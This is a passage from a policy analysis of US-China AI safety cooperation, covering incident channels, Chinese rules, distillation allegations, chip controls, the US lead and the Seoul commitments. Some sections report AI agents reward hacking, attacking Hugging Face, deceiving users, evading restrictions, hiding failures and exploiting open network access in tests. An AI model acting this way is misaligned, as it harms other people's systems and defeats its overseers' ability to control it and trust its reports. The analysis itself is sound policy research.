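A low threshold for alerts would give officials practice in using the line and show them how the other side's agents fail, but every alert would also expose some company's weaknesses to a competitor. A high threshold would make alerts rare, and the first might come during a crisis and be handled by people who had never sent or received one. The governments could avoid part of this problem by letting technical staff exchange minor notices and reserving grave ones for leaders. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

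Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to make the call, working in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American home for them is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The arrangement might help an alert reach the president quickly, but it might also make a Chinese official wonder whether the alert was a technical judgement or a political one. On the Chinese side, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two countries could identify the responsible departments,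 and that several may have to coordinate because AI affects so many sectors.

The two countries already have a Beijing-Washington hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Logogram still argues for a dedicated channel, on the grounds that the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A defence official who answered the phone in the Medicare case might not know what an evaluation exercise was, or why a company's test could end up inside a health database.

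It is also unclear what the Chinese official should do after taking the call. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In the Medicare example, China would probably need enough technical detail to block the agent, and the United States would want some assurance that China would not retaliate while the two sides investigated. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

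| Step | What exists in early December 2026 | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | Developers monitor their own agents, with mixed results | How closely they must monitor them |
| The company tells its government | Voluntary US reviews of new models; Chinese duties on public AI services | A duty to report serious incidents that would feed the channel |
| The government decides whether to notify the other state | An agreement that "incidents" deserve a channel | What counts as an incident |
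| A contact point sends and receives the alert | Direct contacts between senior officials, and hotlines built for other purposes | Which bodies staff the new channel |
| The receiving state responds | No published procedure | What each side should do, and how quickly |

Lim and Kok complained in September that the private sector was missing from the talks. Its absence matters because, as the table shows, a company has to complete the first two steps before any official can act. Officials setting the threshold would also need to know how often agents stray in testing, and OpenAI and Moonshot know that better than the Treasury does. Governments do have a reason to be careful about whom they invite, because a developer that must report every incident above the threshold has an interest in a high one. The two governments could take evidence from companies without letting them set the threshold,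 but neither has said that it will.

### Beijing's version

Chinese officials and scholars also want states to make the rules, but they want many more states involved. China founded WAICO, a Shanghai-based organisation, in July. None of its 29 signatories belongs to the European Union or the G7, which includes the United States, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The article argues that WAICO, even without official authority, could shape how the world adopts AI, though it says Western observers tend to dismiss the founding as a show. Even if the article is correct, an organisation without the United States cannot make a rule that binds OpenAI. It could more plausibly win support for Chinese standards in countries that already use Chinese models.

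At the opening of the World AI Conference, the day after the founding, Xi called for a just and fair system of global AI governance. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* quotes him as saying the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control" and opposing "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". The Business Times reads the remark about national security as a rebuttal of American policy. Washington has cited national security to justify blacklisting Chinese companies and controlling chip exports. In Xi's terms, a country overstretches the concept when it cites its own security to deny others a technology they need.

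Many in Beijing suspect that AI safety will become the next such justification. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reports. When Amodei's September essay combined pacing with export controls, the foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News. These reactions do not necessarily mean that Beijing rejects the substance. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

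Beijing also favours open access to the technology. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, praised China's emphasis on open-source models in China Daily. He described its international cooperation as largely open-source AI, infrastructure and training for developing countries, with developed countries free to take part. Open access suits a country that cannot buy the most advanced American chips and whose companies compete by giving models away. It also complicates the virology protocol, which would require Moonshot to withhold a dangerous model. An official committed to open access could object that American companies were again deciding which technology poorer countries may have. Zhou and Sun do leave room for limits, since Zhou favours common rules where possible and Sun lists biological risks as a shared concern. The Chinese government would probably find it easier to defend a restriction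 it had negotiated itself.

Both governments agree that states should lead, but they disagree about where. Trump rejects "globalist" rules, while Beijing prefers the UN and has built WAICO. The bilateral dialogue is the only official setting that both currently accept, though neither regards it as a place to write rules for the world. Fudan University welcomed the May summit for moving AI towards "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

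### What Chinese rules ask of developers

China already regulates its AI companies, which affects how freely they could sign an agreement with an American one. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst and founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that most duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. After launch, it has duties on content, user protection and labelling AI-generated material.

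Much of this rests on a binding regulation, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. Although the measures apply to services, they also set duties on how companies handle training data and how people label it, and they let regulators inspect the data and the algorithms. A Chinese regulator can therefore learn a good deal about how Moonshot built a model. But the measures do not give an independent evaluator a continuing place inside the lab during training, an arrangement Amodei proposes for American companies.

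The dangers a joint protocol would cover appear mainly in non-binding guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee called TC260, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers validate safety during training, but Zhao stresses that it gives evaluators no enforceable right of access. TC260 also published a guide to the secure deployment of AI agents in July and opened consultation on a guide to developing them in September, but neither is a mandatory standard.

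China's binding rules have a gap around open-weight models. Zhao says that a company that only posts a model's parameters for download may not clearly be providing a service to the public. If it isn't, the duties that come with a public launch may not apply, even though the developer can never take the release back. A company protocol could add duties for these releases that Chinese law seems to lack.

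Whether a company like Moonshot could commit to the protocol before governments act depends on which part it would be signing. Zhao describes no rule that would prevent it from running the virology test on its own model, and Framework 3.0 encourages such testing. Moonshot could also hold a model back, because filing rules set requirements for launching a service but do not require a company to launch one. Chinese companies have accepted voluntary international texts before, including the Seoul commitments of 2024.

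Sending Anthropic a notice would be much riskier. Moonshot would be telling a foreign competitor that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, possibly before Chinese regulators knew. Critics in Washington could also use the notice against Chinese models, which Bessent was already calling "dangerous" in November, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong, giving it another reason to avoid surprising officials. It is even harder to imagine an American evaluator in Moonshot's offices, since Chinese rules do not provide for even a domestic one.

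A Chinese developer therefore seems fairly free to adopt a common test, but would probably need at least informal approval before reporting results abroad. This is an inference from the rules and the political mood, and no Chinese developer is known to have tried either step with an American one. The likely need for approval makes the argument for governments going first much stronger for reporting than for testing.

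### Slow talks with little technical content

Supporters of the developers-first route reply that official talks move too slowly. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) called for a hotline in June 2024, shortly after the Geneva meeting. Twenty-seven months later, the two governments agreed to create a channel, which apparently still does not work. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Sun and Zhou work, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation on the subject. Companies are not always quick either, and SAFA has yet to open. But they took only about two months to go from Hassabis's essay to confirmed joint work on a standards body.

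The talks that do happen may produce little that an engineer could use. A veteran American diplomat who now works on AI safety writes in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated issues. The new dialogue began inside the trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry expects the follow-up work to stay there, according to Global Times. Trade negotiators are unlikely to know technical details such as how many attempts a model should get at a virology question. Bessent has promised exchanges on pre-release testing, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list them. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests more useful topics, such as defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research, both of which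 would require technical experts to take part.

Some American politicians concede that AI developers have more expertise. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people advancing the technology, Scripps News reports. He wants AI leaders to work out standards immediately, but with the government. Governments could also draw on the unofficial talks between Chinese and Western groups. There have been about a dozen since 2023, according to The Korea Times, and officials attended some of them in a private capacity.

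The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model suggest that officials can handle detail. The US and Chinese militaries met in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai in November, where they reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But politics can easily interrupt such talks. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

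The comparison is also weak because the officers at those meetings belong to the forces that operate the ships and aircraft, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng do not operate any frontier models. The officers can order a captain to change course and find out what happened in a near miss. Bessent and He would learn of a runaway agent only after OpenAI or Moonshot had noticed it and either chosen to tell them or been legally required to.

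## The case against shared protocols with Chinese developers

Neither route appeals to people who want American developers to sign nothing with Chinese ones. They see the American lead as a safeguard in itself. Suppose Anthropic's models reach the virology threshold six months before Moonshot's do. For those six months, the only models with that ability are on servers Anthropic controls, behind filters it can improve as it learns how people try to misuse the models. A lead in hacking ability would also help, because if American models are the first to find serious flaws in widely used software, its owners can fix them before attackers have equally good models.

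The protocol could shorten that period. Anthropic would normally cross the threshold first, so it would be the first to hold a model back. Moonshot, still below the threshold, could keep releasing models and catching up without breaking any promise. If it later crossed the threshold and kept quiet, Anthropic would have given up the time for nothing. The notices might also help Moonshot, even with the questions and techniques left out. Its engineers would learn that a model can now perform like a working virologist and roughly when a competitor reached that level, perhaps before the public knew the model existed.

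The bluntest objection comes from David Sacks, a top adviser to Trump on AI, who told Fox News in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that the United States could not check Chinese promises on AI as it had checked Soviet ones on nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Whether anyone could verify such promises is partly a technical question, and his claim about a rejection is hard to confirm. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, left room for talks, though it said substantive ones could start only once Washington had met the difficult condition of showing that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

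Trump often says that whichever nation leads on AI "wins", and he argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. According to VOA, he also does not want the United States to share its technological lead. Yet he agreed to the incident channel, and in November he claimed to have agreed on joint guardrails. Most of these statements, like Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause, are about slowing down or regulating the whole industry, which a shared virology test would not do.

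Chris McGuire thinks the US-China relationship may not be able to support much more than the September summit produced, and he offers a reason that depends less on trust. In panel remarks quoted by VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept limits now. Someone who shares this view might want the United States to widen its lead before negotiating. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

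### The distillation dispute

Opponents can also point to allegations that Chinese companies have distilled American companies' models. To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are especially useful if they include the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before a conclusion, because the second model can then learn the method as well as the result. The developer doesn't need access to the original model's parameters, and it saves money because the competitor has already paid for the research and computing power that made the answers good.

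Developers also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The US government accepts the technique as legitimate but objects to the scale and concealment of the distillation it attributes to Chinese firms. The advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), came from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA. It alleges that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through millions of requests to American models.

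According to the agencies, the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They hid where their requests came from by sending them through intermediaries called "transfer stations". When an American company blocked one route, their systems switched to another. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing rejects the accusation and has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reports.

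Some of the advisory's dates look wrong. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, according to a table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek was still updating that December. The apparent error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but it does not refute the accusation.

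The allegation against Moonshot matters most for the worked example, in which Moonshot and Anthropic are the signatories. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in July K3 ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence, behind Fable 5 and an OpenAI model. If the agencies are right, Moonshot has been secretly breaking Anthropic's terms of use, and Anthropic would have good reason to doubt its word on anything else.

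Distillation also shrinks the lead that opponents want to rely on. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Distillation is a safety problem too, because a copied ability comes without the filters that Anthropic runs around its own model.

Moonshot allegedly obtained billions of tokens of a model's output without any shared protocol. A notice giving a test score and a list of safeguards would reveal very little by comparison, and refusing to sign a protocol would not stop the distillation. The dispute is therefore much stronger evidence that Moonshot might break a promise than that a narrow protocol would leak anything valuable.

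Defenses against distillation could also interfere with joint testing. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise American companies to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. If Moonshot ran the virology test on Claude through an ordinary account, it might get deliberately poor answers and conclude that the model was safe. Moonshot and Anthropic would have to agree on special access or each test only its own models.

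Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to copy their models by distillation, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They have a commercial motive, since cheaper Chinese models are drawing customers away and pushing prices down. OpenAI has warned the US administration that distillation could erode revenue across the industry.

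The forum's members already discuss safety there, and three of them are planning SAFA, which would otherwise make it an obvious place to draft a protocol. But this American industry safety body now also helps its members defend themselves against the developers it would have to invite. Moonshot, for example, could hardly attend a meeting about how to detect its own accounts. The forum could keep separate groups for protocols and defense, but a Chinese company might still suspect that anything it said in one would reach the other. Such a company could more easily join a new body with no role in catching distillers.

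### Protecting the lead

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their models in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security, the Associated Press reports. As a result, Moonshot's engineers have no ordinary, permitted way to examine Claude, while anyone at Anthropic can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. Opponents can also argue, then, that the United States can learn much of what a protocol would tell it about Chinese models by testing them itself. However, it can only do so after a model is released, when nobody can withdraw it.

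On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tightened US chip controls with an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting time on the most advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. American rules already barred these companies from buying the chips, but apparently not from renting them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that as China's purchases fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main parts of the interim rule.

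The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if that centre will give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. TechCrunch estimates that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence too.

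The rule may face legal questions. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to let it regulate such rentals, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The restrictions may also do less harm to Chinese developers as China makes more of its own chips. Mint reports that Bessent said remote access "has been curtailed", but also that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because it was trying to develop competing chips.

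On 15 November, the day before BIS released the rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. In the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree to protect technologies whose theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, and they count knowledge among those technologies. They also plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

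The declaration does not name China, and one person familiar with it cited this in warning against reading too much into it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. But the newspaper also reports that many people see the declaration as building a bloc without China. Such a coalition could offer opponents of a shared protocol an alternative, in which American developers agree on safety tests with companies from friendly countries. The declaration itself, however, deals with supply chains and infrastructure, and sets no test or threshold for a model.

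Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that same week. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, had helped to direct the chip rule. The administration evidently thinks it can hold China back and talk to it at the same time. Beijing may be less willing to separate the two, and a Chinese developer that has just lost access to rented chips has little reason to help an American company.

### How large the lead is

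The longer the US lead in AI lasts, the better it can substitute for an agreement with China. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate uses model data only through December 2025, and several groups have published newer estimates.

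CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January.

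CAISI thinks the gap is widening, the British institute thinks it is narrowing, and an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That is a fair warning, since CAISI is a government body measuring its own country's lead, but its estimate of an eight-month gap is only one month outside the British range.

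Test scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top models from each country only 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). When the best models all score well on a test, months of progress may add only a few points. General scores can also hide a large difference in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in the same month that a joint British and American study gave it 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

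| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | Seven months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About eight months | CAISI |
| Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, July 2026 | Four to seven months | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV |
| Open-weight and closed models from any country, since January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
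| Kimi K3 and top American models in cyberattack ability, July 2026 | 32.2 against 76.2 per cent | Shen |

The cyber result is the best evidence for the opponents' case, because it measures an ability that a lead is supposed to keep from others. None of these comparisons specifically measures help with biological weapons. They also cover mainly released models, so they may miss better ones that American companies keep for internal use. Rankings can change quickly too. The Korea Times reports that K3 had fallen from third to ninth by September as American companies released new models, although Samm Sacks told the newspaper that the overall gap was "narrow and fragile".

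A lead of four to eight months would provide some useful time. If Anthropic's model crossed the virology threshold in January, a Chinese open-weight model might cross it between May and September. Software companies can repair many flaws in a few months, but public health agencies would struggle to prepare for a new pathogen in that time. The lead would delay the biological danger but not remove it, so somebody would still have to persuade Moonshot to test its model before releasing it.

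A small gap also makes opponents more nervous about delay. An American company that is four months ahead loses half its lead by waiting two months, while one that is 14 months ahead would still have a year's lead. Evidence of a small gap therefore weakens the argument that the US can rely on its lead instead of an agreement, but it strengthens the objection to any agreement that would cause much delay.

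### What a narrow protocol would cost

The biological weapons protocol need not slow developers down much. Five testers working full time could complete the two hundred hours of attacks on the filters in a week. Anthropic could keep training the model and using it internally, because the example restricts only its release. The delay would be longer if the filters kept failing, but then Anthropic should probably not release the model anyway. The testers could also do their work during the voluntary government review, which can begin up to 30 days before release. David Sacks' objection is much stronger against a pause or a speed limit.

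A lead also doesn't protect anyone from an accident at the leading company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. The company with the most capable agents will often be the first to discover how they go wrong, and its mistakes could damage computers in China as easily as in the United States. A Chinese company's mistakes could likewise damage American computers. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that an alert system therefore requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

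George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, was less hopeful, telling the same reporters that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. A precedent from 1999 is also discouraging. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, even though both sides had an interest in avoiding a crisis.

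Opponents could still question whether any of this requires a signed agreement. Anthropic could give the virology test to every developer it thought might need it, publish what it had learned from its own accidents, and leave the rest to Moonshot. That would provide many of the benefits without relying on Moonshot to keep a promise, and American companies could start immediately. But Moonshot would remain free to skip the test, or to run it, find that its model had crossed the threshold, and release the parameters anyway. Publishing more research wouldn't prevent that. Moonshot would have to agree to withhold the model, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to trust that commitment.

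## Shared worries and promises already made

To decide whether to trust Moonshot, Anthropic could ask whether Moonshot has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons, since companies are more likely to keep promises to do what they already want to do. It could also examine how well Chinese developers have kept their existing safety promises. Moonshot would have equally good reason to examine Anthropic's record.

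### What Chinese companies and officials worry about

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he traces the difference to recursive self-improvement. The leading American companies are racing towards it, and their executives think it may soon advance faster than people can control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they believe that point is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Companies that don't expect a crisis soon have little reason to slow down, especially if they are trying to catch up.

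Chan says Beijing worries more about political and social harm. Officials don't want AI to produce deepfakes of leaders or depart from the official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They also worry that chatbots could make people emotionally dependent, endanger children or help set off a mass movement against the Communist Party.

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety, gave a similar account in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, describing Chinese developers as more concerned with building useful applications than with self-improvement loops. Official testing plans also fit Chan's account. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an institute under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark with six dimensions: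 content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of those headings mentions weapons or hacking, although some of the 31 risks the benchmark is meant to cover might.

Chan may overstate the contrast on self-improvement. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, more and more Chinese scientists see it as a promising route to human-level AI, though they don't generally expect software to improve itself in a sudden explosion. So Chan seems right about how soon Chinese researchers expect trouble, but they are familiar with the subject. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that nobody in China discusses the dangers of AI.

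The word "safety" can also mislead an American negotiator. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions that supplement a Chinese safety standard, some written by a key body in its drafting. The questions check whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that academic research can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese safety pledge contributed to the standards. If Moonshot told Anthropic that its model had passed a safety test, Anthropic would need to know whether the test covered dangerous knowledge about viruses or political statements about Taiwan. A joint protocol could avoid this confusion by naming the ability it measures.

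### Where the fears overlap

Chan identifies two dangers that have recently received more attention in Beijing, and American developers fear both.

Chan begins with cyberattacks. When Chinese users took up OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI agent operate a computer, officials warned that it could leak data and expose users to hackers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. The head of China's main security agency later warned that critical infrastructure was vulnerable to AI-led attacks from adversaries, and pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic models. An American security company used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. The company did not release the tool, but Chan says it gave the Chinese pause.

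The other danger is an agent that people can't control. Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face. Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at China's internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents.

Chinese models misbehave too. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* cites a Reuters report that, in tests, Chinese agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and hid their failures. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read Chinese developers' technical papers for *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. He found accounts of agents exploiting network access left open in their test environments and sometimes crashing their developers' own systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured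 environment or damaging anyone else's computers.

Colville traces the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI named this as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. In a June paper on training coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Engineers at Alibaba and OpenAI are therefore struggling with the same fault, regardless of their governments' views on superintelligence.

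Chan gives biological weapons less attention in his essay, but he says neither country wants terrorists to use AI to create viruses. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee had already called for oversight of AI safety and grouped the subject with biological security, cybersecurity and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI.

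The overlap is limited because China and the United States each fear cyberattacks partly from the other. Either government might welcome a protocol that kept hacking tools from criminals but refuse to let its developers reveal what their models could do for its military. Biological terrorism and runaway agents are easier subjects because neither government would want them to succeed.

Officials may also recognise a danger without giving it much priority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI in a November 2025 report but gave it medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. In the same report, CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT wrote the report before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, so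 it may give the risk higher priority now.

Some Chinese developers have begun to act on these concerns. According to Concordia AI's September and October briefs, Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a new safety department, and Moonshot curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi. Moonshot's move is encouraging for the worked example because the company apparently accepts that it should restrict some dangerous abilities.

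But countries that share a fear of accidents may still not tell each other when one happens. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she discusses how a major security incident might change Beijing's view of open-weight releases and, citing its handling of COVID-19, suggests it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. That would seriously hinder incident reporting, but a common test could still work because Moonshot could run it before anything went wrong.

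### From Geneva to the scientists' red lines

US developers and Chinese experts were discussing these dangers before their governments were. In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. A private mediation firm, the Shaikh Group, convened the meetings. The meetings apparently produced no public text, so the participants cannot be held to any promise. The Chinese participants the newspaper described came from universities and state-backed bodies, so these talks were not quite between rival developers.

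Senior Chinese and Western scientists have issued public statements through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) cites joint statements by leading scientists from both sides as evidence of common concern. The March 2024 dialogue in Beijing proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines.

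The red line on weapons covers nearly the same danger as the virology protocol. The one on self-improvement shows that some eminent Chinese scientists took that risk seriously two years before Chan wrote, even if companies and officials considered it remote. Participants in a later dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to set verifiable red lines. But the scientists can't bind the companies, and their red lines, like a statute, would still need tests and thresholds.

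### The Seoul commitments

Companies made firmer promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company. Singer says the organisers had approached other Chinese companies and that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. The UK government added more signatories in February 2025.

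AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. It also promised to assess its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.

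The companies also promised to write down in advance what they would do if a model reached a risk threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed to assign staff and resources to these duties, report publicly on how they were doing so, and explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking their work.

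These duties resemble the virology protocol, but each company writes its own version. Anthropic could use a practical laboratory test and Zhipu a multiple-choice exam, and both could be keeping their word. The text includes a promise "to work toward information sharing" but doesn't require either company to warn the other about a dangerous model.

The promise also has two sizeable exceptions. A company may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold information from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Both exceptions are reasonable in a fast-moving field, but they make it hard to say exactly when a company has broken its promise.

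### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and CAICT announced the commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu among the signatories. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since the two share many promises and some wording. He adds that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the original.

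| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; use internal and external attackers | Use specialist teams to attack models before release or update; give priority to reliability and to fields such as health, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no further detail |
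| Halting | Don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Open-weight models | No specific duty | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model parameters from theft | Guard against poisoned training data, encrypt operating data, run penetration tests and prepare for security incidents |
| Publication | Publish a framework by February 2025 and report on how it works in practice | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no required document or deadline |
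| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |

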